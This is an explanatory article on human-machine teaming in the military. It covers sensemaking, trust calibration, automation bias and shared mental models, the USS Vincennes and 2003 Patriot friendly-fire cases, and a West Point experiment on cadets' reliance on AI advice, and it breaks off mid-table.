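# Human-machine teaming in the military: sensemaking, trust and shared learning with AI

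## The ideas of sensemaking, trust and teamwork

Human-machine teaming is the practice of giving people and machines interdependent parts of the same job. In armed forces the machine is usually software. It may pick out vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, draft a plan for a brigade or fly an aircraft alongside a crewed one. Much of it is decision support, where the software sorts information or recommends an option and a person decides. Military writers use the term "human-machine teaming" broadly. The Atlantic Council's think-tank paper *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) includes human operators' work with semi-autonomous machines in the term, and argues that armed forces that neglect such teaming risk losing their edge to competitors.

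Most of the research behind the term is older than present-day AI. Psychologists studied how fire commanders and army officers make sense of a confusing scene. Engineers studied why crews trusted faulty autopilots and switched off good ones, and teamwork researchers asked what crew members have to know about each other. The three groups' terms overlap enough to cause confusion, so it helps to apply them all to one example.

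### Sensemaking and the data-frame model

In an invented example, a warship is patrolling off a coast with oil platforms. Its radar picks up a new contact 40 nautical miles away, flying at 110 knots and 1,500 feet, on a line from the coast over one of the platforms and on towards the ship. The radar gives the watch officer the contact's position, speed and height, but she still has to work out what it is.

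Sensemaking is building and revising an explanation of what is going on when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The organisational theorist Karl Weick popularised the term in the 1990s, and the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed it into a model of how an individual thinks. In *FOCUS*, the report of a three-year project for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is the working explanation that determines what a person notices in the data and how they interpret it. Jennifer Phillips, who worked on the same research, describes a frame as a story, a script or a map.

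The officer forms her first frame from very little data. The contact's speed and height fit a helicopter and its course fits a flight to the platform, so she takes it for the morning crew change. Sieck and colleagues call such starting data anchors and say there are three or four at most. The frame then guides what she looks for. She watches for a descent near the platform and listens on the frequency that offshore pilots use. She gives no thought to the radar echo, which is rather weak for a helicopter, because the crew-change explanation does not depend on it. An officer who had started the watch with a warning of attack would have looked at the echo first. In this model, thinking shapes the data from the start, so there are no raw data.

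Ten minutes later the contact passes over the platform without slowing or descending, contrary to what her frame had led her to expect. The model focuses on how she responds to this anomaly. Sieck and colleagues distinguish six activities, in no fixed order. She can elaborate the frame to include the possibility that the helicopter is going to another platform further out. She can preserve it by explaining the anomaly away, for instance by supposing that the pilot has overshot and will turn. Or she can question it by checking something she had taken for granted. She calls the platform and learns that its helideck is out of use and that nobody there is expecting a flight.

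Now she has data but no frame that explains them, so she has to seek one. According to Sieck and colleagues, even experts do this by piecing together fragments of cause-and-effect knowledge, since hardly anyone has a complete theory of such an open-ended situation. She thinks of two candidates, a light aircraft off its course and a one-way attack drone, and compares them by looking for evidence that would distinguish them. A lost pilot would probably answer a radio call, but she gets no answer and the course stays steady. So she reframes, using the silence and the straight course as her new anchors. She now interprets the weak echo, which she had passed over, as a sign of a small airframe, and her goal changes from logging traffic to defending the ship.

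Preserving a frame can be reasonable. Radar pictures are full of oddities that mean nothing, and an officer who dropped her explanation at each oddity would never settle on one. But the habit reinforces itself. Some of the project's material came from fourteen accounts of people who got lost while driving, and Sieck and colleagues describe how a driver with the wrong map in mind goes on to misidentify one landmark after another.

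Better evidence comes from army specialists in information operations, who try to influence what opponents and local people think. Six experts and six novices read series of 11 to 17 situation reports from Bosnia, with irrelevant messages mixed in. Both groups looked for causes and connections in much the same way. The experts found more of them and more often doubted the quality of the data, while novices tended to take reports at face value and to dismiss important ones as irrelevant. In a later experiment, participants read about a bus for Serb students in Kosovo whose ridership fell from 60 to 80 a day to 10 after the US Army withdrew its armoured escort. Half of the experts asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 4% of trained novices and 10% of laypeople. Half of the experts also asked who was really making the decision, compared with 9% of trained novices and 5% of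 laypeople. The students' mothers were making it, but only three participants in the experiment thought of that.

So experience seems to help people ask better questions. It also makes them more confident, though the two do not always go together. In another scenario, US officers had reported that an Afghan governor was meeting with their enemies. Participants with field experience were at first about 71% confident that they understood the situation, compared with 53% for laypeople. The real governor had been trying to improve relations between the factions in his province, but only 12% of the experienced group considered this explanation. These studies are small, cover one military trade and come from the team that built the model, and they support the model's general outline better than its details.

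Sieck and colleagues argued in 2007 that analysis tools can change the data an analyst has to make sense of but cannot give her a finished understanding, because she interprets even a polished summary through her own frames. Their conclusion matters more now than it did then. If the ship's software had labeled the contact "helicopter" from the start, the label would have been one more piece of data for the officer, and very likely her first anchor. She would still have waited for the descent and ignored the echo, but with more confidence.

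### Situation awareness and recognition-primed decisions

Situation awareness overlaps with sensemaking, and aviation researchers took up the term earlier and use it more widely. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as having three levels. The first is perceiving what is present, which for the officer is a contact at 22 nautical miles and 110 knots, on a steady bearing. The second is understanding what that means for her goals, in this case that a drone is probably attacking the ship. The third is projecting what comes next, which at that speed is an arrival in twelve minutes. A person can be right at one level and wrong at another. While the officer believed the contact was the crew-change flight, she had correctly read accurate numbers on her screen, but she was wrong about what they meant and what would happen next.

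Situation awareness is the state of a person's knowledge at a given moment, and sensemaking is the process by which she reaches that state or fails to. Some researchers regard the two as rival theories. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley replied that critics of her three-level model had misread it, and she reviewed sensemaking as one of several newer accounts of the same subject. The distinction is useful to designers whichever side is right. A clearer display may help an officer who does not know the contact's height, but it will not help one who knows the height and has explained it away.

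Recognition-primed decision-making is about how experienced people choose what to do. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, doubted that anyone in a burning building could list the options, score each one and take the best, as in textbook decision theory. They interviewed 26 fire commanders, averaging 23 years' experience, about difficult fires, and examined 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12% of these cases. In over 80%, he had recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew and had taken the action that goes with that kind. Later versions of the model add that a commander who had doubts would imagine carrying out the action to see whether it would work. The central claim, as stated in Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed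 Decision Model*, is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option first.

The study relied on memory, and the researchers had to infer many of the alternatives themselves because the commanders seldom felt they had been choosing. However, the interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and accepted another account only when they found none. Research on military commanders supports the same conclusion. In 1993, Kaempf, Wolf and Miller classed 95% of 183 decisions by tactical commanders as recognition. In 87% of those, the commander had matched features to a familiar type, and in the other 13% he had built a story to explain what he saw.

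Once the officer on the warship decides that the contact is an attack drone, she sounds the alarm and assigns a weapon without comparing responses, because that is the usual way to deal with a drone at 22 miles. Recognition lets her move quickly from a frame to an action, and just as quickly when the frame is wrong. Sensemaking is the slower work that starts when a situation does not look typical. A machine recommendation can supply either the frame or the first option, which in this research is usually the only one considered.

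### Trust and reliance

Whether the officer lets it do so depends partly on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because a person doesn't need to trust a machine if she can check its output at leisure or if its failure wouldn't harm her.

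Reliance is what the officer does with the software's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, which is trust. That attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour, such as reliance, if circumstances allow. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust, in another much-cited definition, as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See have good reason to separate the steps, since workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour. An officer with three other contacts to watch may accept the software's label although she distrusts it, while a colleague who thinks highly of the software may be too busy to consult it. A log of accepted recommendations therefore does not measure trust, and a questionnaire about trust does not predict very well what people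 will do when a drone is twelve minutes away.

People may rely on automation when they should not, or reject it when it would help. Lee and See, using terms from Parasuraman and Riley, call the first error misuse and the second disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in paper mills refused to work with automatic controllers. Lee and See propose appropriate trust as the remedy for both.

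Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It has good resolution when large differences in capability produce similarly large differences in trust. It has high specificity when it is tied to particular functions and moments. The ship's software might be excellent at classifying airliners and poor at classifying anything small and slow, and it might get worse in heavy rain. An officer who trusts it "fairly well" in general will trust it too little with airliners and too much with drones.

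Lee and See group the evidence on which trust is based into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system has done so far, such as its record on the last hundred contacts. Process is how it works, for example that it classifies by speed and height and ignores the strength of the echo. Purpose is what its designers built it for, which may have been sorting civil air traffic. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. An officer who knows only the record cannot tell whether today's contact resembles the ones in it.

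Commanders may not be able to prevent misuse by picking sceptical people for the job. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust when the machine changes.

They also point to research in which people responded to computers socially and liked software whose phrasing suited their temperament. Language models have made that finding more important. *AI as Teammate or Tool* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws partly on healthcare, describes a "fluency trap" in which smooth output often raises trust without improving decisions.

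### When a person improves on the machine

Suppose the software classifies each contact as a threat or not a threat, and the officer makes the final decision. Each case then has one of four outcomes.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Right answer | Right answer thrown away |
| Advice is wrong | Error goes through | Error caught |

Automation bias is the tendency to let errors through because the advice came from a machine. The term also covers failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a warship's crew takes the lack of an alert to mean there is no threat. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that a person should have followed. Researchers have measured how often people, including West Point cadets, show automation bias.

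Let *a* be the probability that the machine is right. Let *r* be the probability that the officer accepts its advice when it is right, and *w* the probability that she accepts it when it is wrong. She ends up with the right answer in two ways. Either the machine is right and she goes along with it, which happens with probability *ar*, or the machine is wrong and she overrules it, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*). With only two verdicts available, overruling a wrong one always gives the right one. So

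P(final answer right) = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

A machine that judges 1,000 contacts and is right 90% of the time gets 900 right and 100 wrong. Three officers might respond to its advice in the following ways.

| Officer | *r* | *w* | Right answers thrown away | Errors caught | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant | 0.95 | 0.6 | 45 | 40 | 89.5% |
| Discriminating | 0.95 | 0.2 | 45 | 80 | 93.5% |
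| Averse | 0.6 | 0.2 | 360 | 80 | 62% |

The over-reliant officer does slightly worse than the machine would have done alone. The averse officer catches as many of the machine's errors as the discriminating officer does, but she still does great damage because she also rejects many of a good machine's correct answers.

The general condition follows in two lines. The officer improves on the machine alone when *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) is greater than *a*. Subtracting *ar* from both sides leaves

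(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) > *a*(1 − *r*).

The left side is the errors she catches, and the right side is the correct answers she rejects. Dividing gives (1 − *w*)/(1 − *r*) > *a*/(1 − *a*). When *a* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one. Only the discriminating officer meets this condition, with a ratio of 16, compared with 8 for the over-reliant officer and 2 for the averse one.

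This becomes harder as machines become more accurate. At 99% accuracy the required ratio is 99, and the discriminating officer, with the same habits as before, now lowers overall accuracy from 99% to just under 95%. A person overseeing a very accurate system can improve its results only if she rarely interferes and is nearly always right when she does.

General wariness does not help either. If the officer cannot tell good advice from bad, *r* and *w* are equal, and rejecting verdicts loses more right answers than it gains, so long as the machine is right more than half the time. Suppose she knows that the machine is 90% reliable and so accepts nine verdicts in ten, chosen at random. She is right 82% of the time. Her trust matches the machine's average reliability, but she would have done better to accept every verdict. She needs the specificity that Lee and See describe, with trust that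 drops for the slow contact in the rain and stays high for the airliner. That requires evidence other than the verdict itself, such as the echo, the closed helideck or the unanswered call. If the verdict has become the anchor of her frame, she is unlikely to look for that evidence, and *w* goes up.

The formula leaves out several things. It treats shooting down a helicopter and letting a drone through as equivalent mistakes, although no navy does. It also uses a single figure for accuracy, even though a machine that said "no threat" to everything would be 99% accurate in waters where one contact in a hundred is hostile. Finally, it omits how well the officer would have done unaided. If she is right 80% of the time alone, even the over-reliant partnership improves on her performance, but that is a weak argument for keeping her in the loop.

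### Shared mental models

The discussion so far has covered an officer judging a machine's conclusions. Most military work involves more people and more communication between them, and researchers who study teams usually say that the members need a shared mental model. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which she uses to explain it and predict what it will do. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US National Academies committee for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a shared mental model as a consistent understanding among teammates of the equipment, the task, how the team works and each other. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) reduce this to a task model of goals and procedures and a team model of roles and expectations. In studies of human teams, members whose models are both similar and accurate work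 together better and perform better.

People who share a model can still know different things. The watch officer knows the contact's track, and the flight-deck crew know which aircraft are ready. In a good crew, their knowledge overlaps enough for each to know whom to ask and what the others will need. Their goals can also differ. A reviewer of the committee's work, in a paper also titled *Human-AI Teaming*, gives the example of soldiers who must secure a position while pilots destroy a target. The position is not safe until the target has gone. If the enemy has already abandoned the target, both groups' aims change, and each group has to learn that the other's have changed. The committee concedes that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear".

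When a team includes a machine, training can provide half of the shared model. The officer can learn that the software bases its assessments on speed and height and has no access to the platform's flight schedule. The other half is harder, because the software needs some representation of what she is doing and what she will want next. The committee describes an experiment in which a synthetic teammate joined two people in controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It communicated adequately in restricted English but did not anticipate what its partners needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people then adopted the same pattern of communication, and coordination broke down across the whole team. The same line of research also found that a synthetic teammate with good coordination habits could coach people to coordinate better. Software is now far more fluent,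 but the crew's problem was the teammate's failure to anticipate their needs. Researchers have since run experiments specifically on co-learning, the way people and machines change each other through repeated work.

### Teammate or tool

Researchers have long argued about what to call a machine like the synthetic crew member. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the debate, traces it to the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped that people would think with a computer as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between.

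The National Academies committee favors the term "teammate". It defines a team as a group of members with their own roles who depend on each other to reach a goal, so a machine that takes on a role and works interdependently can belong to one without resembling a person. The committee thinks the partnership between people and working animals is a better comparison, and it objects to human-like features in AI systems because they are misleading. In an exchange with McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates*, the psychologist Nancy Cooke likewise proposed thinking of machine teammates as another species. The committee also argues that teaming does not entail a loss of human control, because being on a team does not determine who commands whom. Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that advances in AI require machines to act as teammates "rather than mere tools".

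Critics worry more about how calling AI a teammate or partner affects people than about how those words are defined. "When we say 'partner', we anthropomorphize AI and that's a mistake," the computer scientist Oren Etzioni said in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*. He would have people treat AI as a powerful tool, because only its answers matter, whereas a human colleague also has feelings to consider. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has warned that the teammate metaphor may lead people to lose control of the systems they work with. Use of these terms has outpaced the evidence, according to *What's in a Name* (2026), a study of how the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect people's acceptance of AI. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" as a third metaphor and reports applying it to system designs for intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance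 and missile defence.

The committee has the stronger argument about control, since a private and a general are on the same side and nobody infers that the private gives the orders. Its argument about the effect of the word is weaker, because it warns against anthropomorphism and then recommends a term that encourages it. If Lee and See are right, the report's readers already respond to machines socially. The committee's case also rests more on expert judgement than on results. The first of the seven research gaps it lists is that nobody knows whether models of human or animal teams suit teams that include AI. Even the summary of the National Academies report introduces AI as a "tool" and, a sentence later, describes the need for it to work well "as a teammate".

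The term "teammate" is most useful for setting requirements for designers. A designer who thinks of the warship's software as a tool will ask whether its label for the contact is correct. One who thinks of it as a teammate will also ask whether it can show the officer the evidence for the label, and whether it can show her the notice about the closed helideck before she thinks of calling the platform. The officer doesn't need to regard the software as a comrade for any of this, and given the arithmetic of *r* and *w*, she probably shouldn't give it the benefit of the doubt she would give a comrade.

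## Air-defence errors by the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* detected an aircraft leaving the Iranian airport of Bandar Abbas and shot it down seven minutes later. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The errors of 1988 and 2003 seem to be opposites, because the *Vincennes* crew disregarded accurate data from their equipment, while the Patriot crews accepted incorrect output from theirs.

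### The seven minutes before the *Vincennes* fired

The ship's Aegis combat system linked a long-range radar to computers that could track many contacts at once, and it recorded its measurements. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the recordings with testimony from the combat information centre, the room from which the captain directed the ship in combat. The recordings and testimony differ on the aircraft's transponder code and on whether it was climbing.

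The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, which handled both military and civil traffic, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April. Now the *Vincennes* was firing on Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and it was turning so hard to bring the other to bear that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. The aircraft that American ships challenged by radio were also usually military. Of the 150 challenges they had issued in the Gulf over the previous month, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners.

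A transponder answers a radar's query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit, and Aegis recorded no other. The ship's identification supervisor checked the airline timetable when the contact appeared, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. About three minutes after take-off, he read a Mode II code, 1100, on a separate indicator. The ship's intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14.

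The signal was probably genuine but came from another aircraft. The indicator picked up signals from a set distance, which the operator had to change by hand as a contact moved. He had selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without adjusting the distance, so the indicator was still picking up signals from the airfield as the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The reading did not recur, and when the tactical information coordinator queried the contact again, the only response was Mode III.

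By then the idea that the aircraft was an F-14 had spread through the room. The table compares the recorded data with what the crew did and reported. All times are Iranian local time.

| Time | Aegis data on the contact | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles away, Mode III 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The supervisor reports Mode II and a possible F-14; a crew member tags the contact "F-14" on the large screen |
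| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The senior air-warfare officer reports an Iranian F-14 to the task force commander |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire at the range where he had planned to shoot |
| 10:23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Reports of falling altitude reach the air-warfare officer |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles |

The coordinator who had found only Mode III was the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending, though his own console showed its altitude rising. He called out updates whenever the internal circuit was free, and towards the end he was shouting. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously changed the data to match. In terms of the data-frame model, he would have preserved his frame by misreading a number. Fogarty also raised the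 possibility that the coordinator read out ranges, which were falling, and that his listeners took them for altitudes.

The displays made the mistake hard to spot. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, showed each contact's position, course, speed and label, but could not show live altitude, which appeared in a small text readout on each console. The air-warfare officer, who sat beside Rogers, had a readout in front of him but trusted the people making the reports and did not check it. He told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers, who was watching the gunboats, had known of a possible air threat for less than four minutes.

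A few people correctly suspected that the contact was an airliner. One officer in the room jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", the Navy's abbreviation for commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the frigate USS *Sides*, some 18 miles away, two crew members thought the contact was an airliner, but their tactical officer did not recall hearing them say so.

The mistaken account of the aircraft's flight persisted after the engagement. Several crew members remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but according to the tapes, it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell. When Fogarty's findings came out, the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first told the public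 that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on the computer's data alone, and General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this, arguing that the contact had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had ignored repeated warnings, and that no sensor reading ruled out a fighter. His argument is reasonable on the transponder, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and flew along civil routes. It is weaker on altitude, which Fogarty's report called one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

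Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe pointed out in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report, and its radar operators could not even judge a contact's size. The system displayed a steady climb and a code that an airliner would use, which the crew had to interpret. People supplied both labels, "unknown-assumed enemy" and "F-14". The evidence therefore does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The paper uses the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do. Once somebody had typed "F-14", the large screen showed the crew their own mistake as if it were data, and nobody corrected it. An uncorrected target record was a similar failure in the Minab school strike of February 2026.

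### Two aircraft over Iraq

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control van with a very small crew. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a soldier authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a soldier stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army from the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in crowded airspace where contacts were much easier to confuse. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement.

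Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. A Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery therefore appeared to be the target, and its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its soldiers.

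Several safeguards had already failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's identification equipment was not responding to queries, probably because of a power fault, although it appeared to the crew to be working. The battery was also operating alone, without the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause.

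After this, commanders tried to put a person back into the sequence. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it came off standby. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, whom The Register (2004) named as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley believes that the launch crew never knew for certain what they had hit.

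Of the eleven targets that Patriot units engaged during the campaign, nine were ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same period, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Counting each sortie once, Patriot mistook about one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. A crew could therefore have seen the system handle thousands of aircraft correctly, even though a target it engaged had nearly a one-in-five chance of being friendly. The sample is tiny and leaves out any false alarms that crews rejected, but it shows why the system's overall record was a poor guide to its reliability in the few cases when it selected a target to engage.

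### Hawley on supervising automation

In 2004 Hawley received by email a question from Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, about how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns had not surprised Hawley. In 1992 he had written a paper warning of trouble if the Army relied on automatic mode, but it had no effect. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

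His explanation starts with the operator's job, which automation changes to supervising a system that is usually right and stepping in when it is wrong. People do this badly because staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work, and after a long run of correct results they start to skip checks. An operator who has not been following the air picture then has to rebuild it before she can judge the alert. She has only seconds to do this, and the easiest thing to do in that time is accept the system's output.

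Supervising the system also takes more skill than the manual job it replaced. A supervisor has to know how the system classifies contacts to recognise when it is likely to get one wrong, but gets less practice because the machine does the routine work. Simulators help only partly, since the situations that call for intervention are the extreme ones that are hardest to stage. Patriot's design made intervention harder because its automatic mode offered few points at which a person could influence an engagement short of stopping it. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

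Much of this was a matter of policy. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified contacts, but Hawley found that this information was never included in operator training. The Army cut training and crew experience after 1991, drilled soldiers in fixed routines, and encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". He thought that the crews of 2003 did what the Army had taught them, and that the reprimand a board recommended for the tactical director was unfair.

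Hawley's account is partly personal, and he admits that his field can predict the kinds of error automation will produce much better than their number or timing. He does not want to remove automatic modes, because an operator facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles would be overwhelmed if they tried to check every shot.

### How opposite the failures were

The Tornado shootdown fits the contrast best. The system misclassified the aircraft and the crew did not overrule it, which is one of the four outcomes of advice described earlier. The F/A-18 shootdown fits less well. Hawley counts over-reliance on automation as a major cause of both, but by April the commanders no longer trusted the system enough to let it fire unprompted. Their precaution failed because the director either did not know or did not remember what his order would make the batteries do. More scepticism about the system's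 classifications would not have filled this gap in his mental model.

The trouble on the *Vincennes* also began with trust in an instrument, when the supervisor read a real code from an indicator but attached it to the wrong aircraft. After that, crew members relied on each other more than on the equipment. Advice to trust the machine more would not have helped them decide which of two machine readings to believe.

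Expectation contributed to both errors. The *Vincennes* crew were waiting for an F-14. Patriot officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) conceded that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Neither crew used an independent source that could have contradicted its first explanation. The *Vincennes*'s air-warfare officer had one within reach, a readout. The Patriot crews had less to draw on because, according to the Defense Science Board, a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own battalion.

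The contrast is most useful for choosing remedies. The decision-maker on the *Vincennes* needed accurate data, while those in the Patriot batteries needed reasons to doubt the system and time to do so.

### What the Navy and the Army changed

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the identification indicator follow the selected contact automatically. He also wanted some target drones in exercises to fly like airliners. Nobody faced discipline. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

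Fogarty's report also called for research into stress aboard ships with such complex systems. The Navy's main programme of this kind, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), ran through the 1990s. Its researchers put naval officers through simulated patrols in crowded coastal waters, with ambiguous contacts and little time. The 1993 study that classed most tactical decisions as recognition drew on Aegis crews and contributed to this work.

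Researchers at a Navy laboratory in San Diego built a prototype display around the way officers seemed to think. It showed a contact's history as well as its current readings, and set out the evidence for and against each possible identity. Such a display would have shown Flight 655's climb as a rising line.

TADMUS researchers also taught naval teams to recognise signs of stress in each other and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Simulated patrols can show whether these methods help a crew, but not how often they prevent an error at sea.

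The Army moved faster at first. Within days of the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and it still controlled their engagements in 2017. By December 2004 the US Army had reported changes to hardware, software and procedures. The Army added a layer of oversight to firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors taught soldiers to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong.

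Retraining went less well. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post, whose design resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The extra staff were meant to give the battalion a better picture of the air. But the unit finished its training without reaching the required performance, and Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly omitted these problems. Hawley also reviewed about twenty years of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of the *Vincennes*, although specialists in the field had discussed it widely.

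By 2017 soldiers still habitually doubted the machine, but the effort to build the expertise that makes doubt useful had not lasted as well. Training courses were not much longer than before, and the Army still moved soldiers to other posts before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as scripted.

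## An experiment on West Point cadets and the public

Accident inquiries can explain how one crew came to believe or ignore a machine, but not how often people do so, because nobody counts the times a crew follows bad advice and no harm results. An experimenter can measure a rate by giving many people the same task and making some of the advice wrong on purpose. Kahn and colleagues, whose paper cites the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, did this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as 702 young members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The difference looks real, but there is much less evidence for the researchers' suggestion that military education produced it.

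### The aircraft task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Three features distinguished the two: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants practised on five clear images with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten test images, about as long as the Patriot crew had over Kuwait. The researchers partly obscured the aircraft in the five easier images and completely hid one of the three features in the five harder ones.

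After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing", and whether its advice was right. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In roughly one trial in nine, they instead learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

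The design's main strength is that it collects an answer both before and after the advice, which shows when bad advice misled someone into changing a right answer to a wrong one. With only a final answer, researchers could not distinguish that person from someone who had misread the image.

The cadets were all taking West Point's compulsory introductory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them, and 45% completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course points. They took a median of 12 minutes. For the comparison group, Kahn and colleagues used only respondents to an earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

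### Two rates for the same error

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the image. They called it automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, and algorithm aversion when someone did not follow correct advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, whether the advice was right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
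| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Modelled rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

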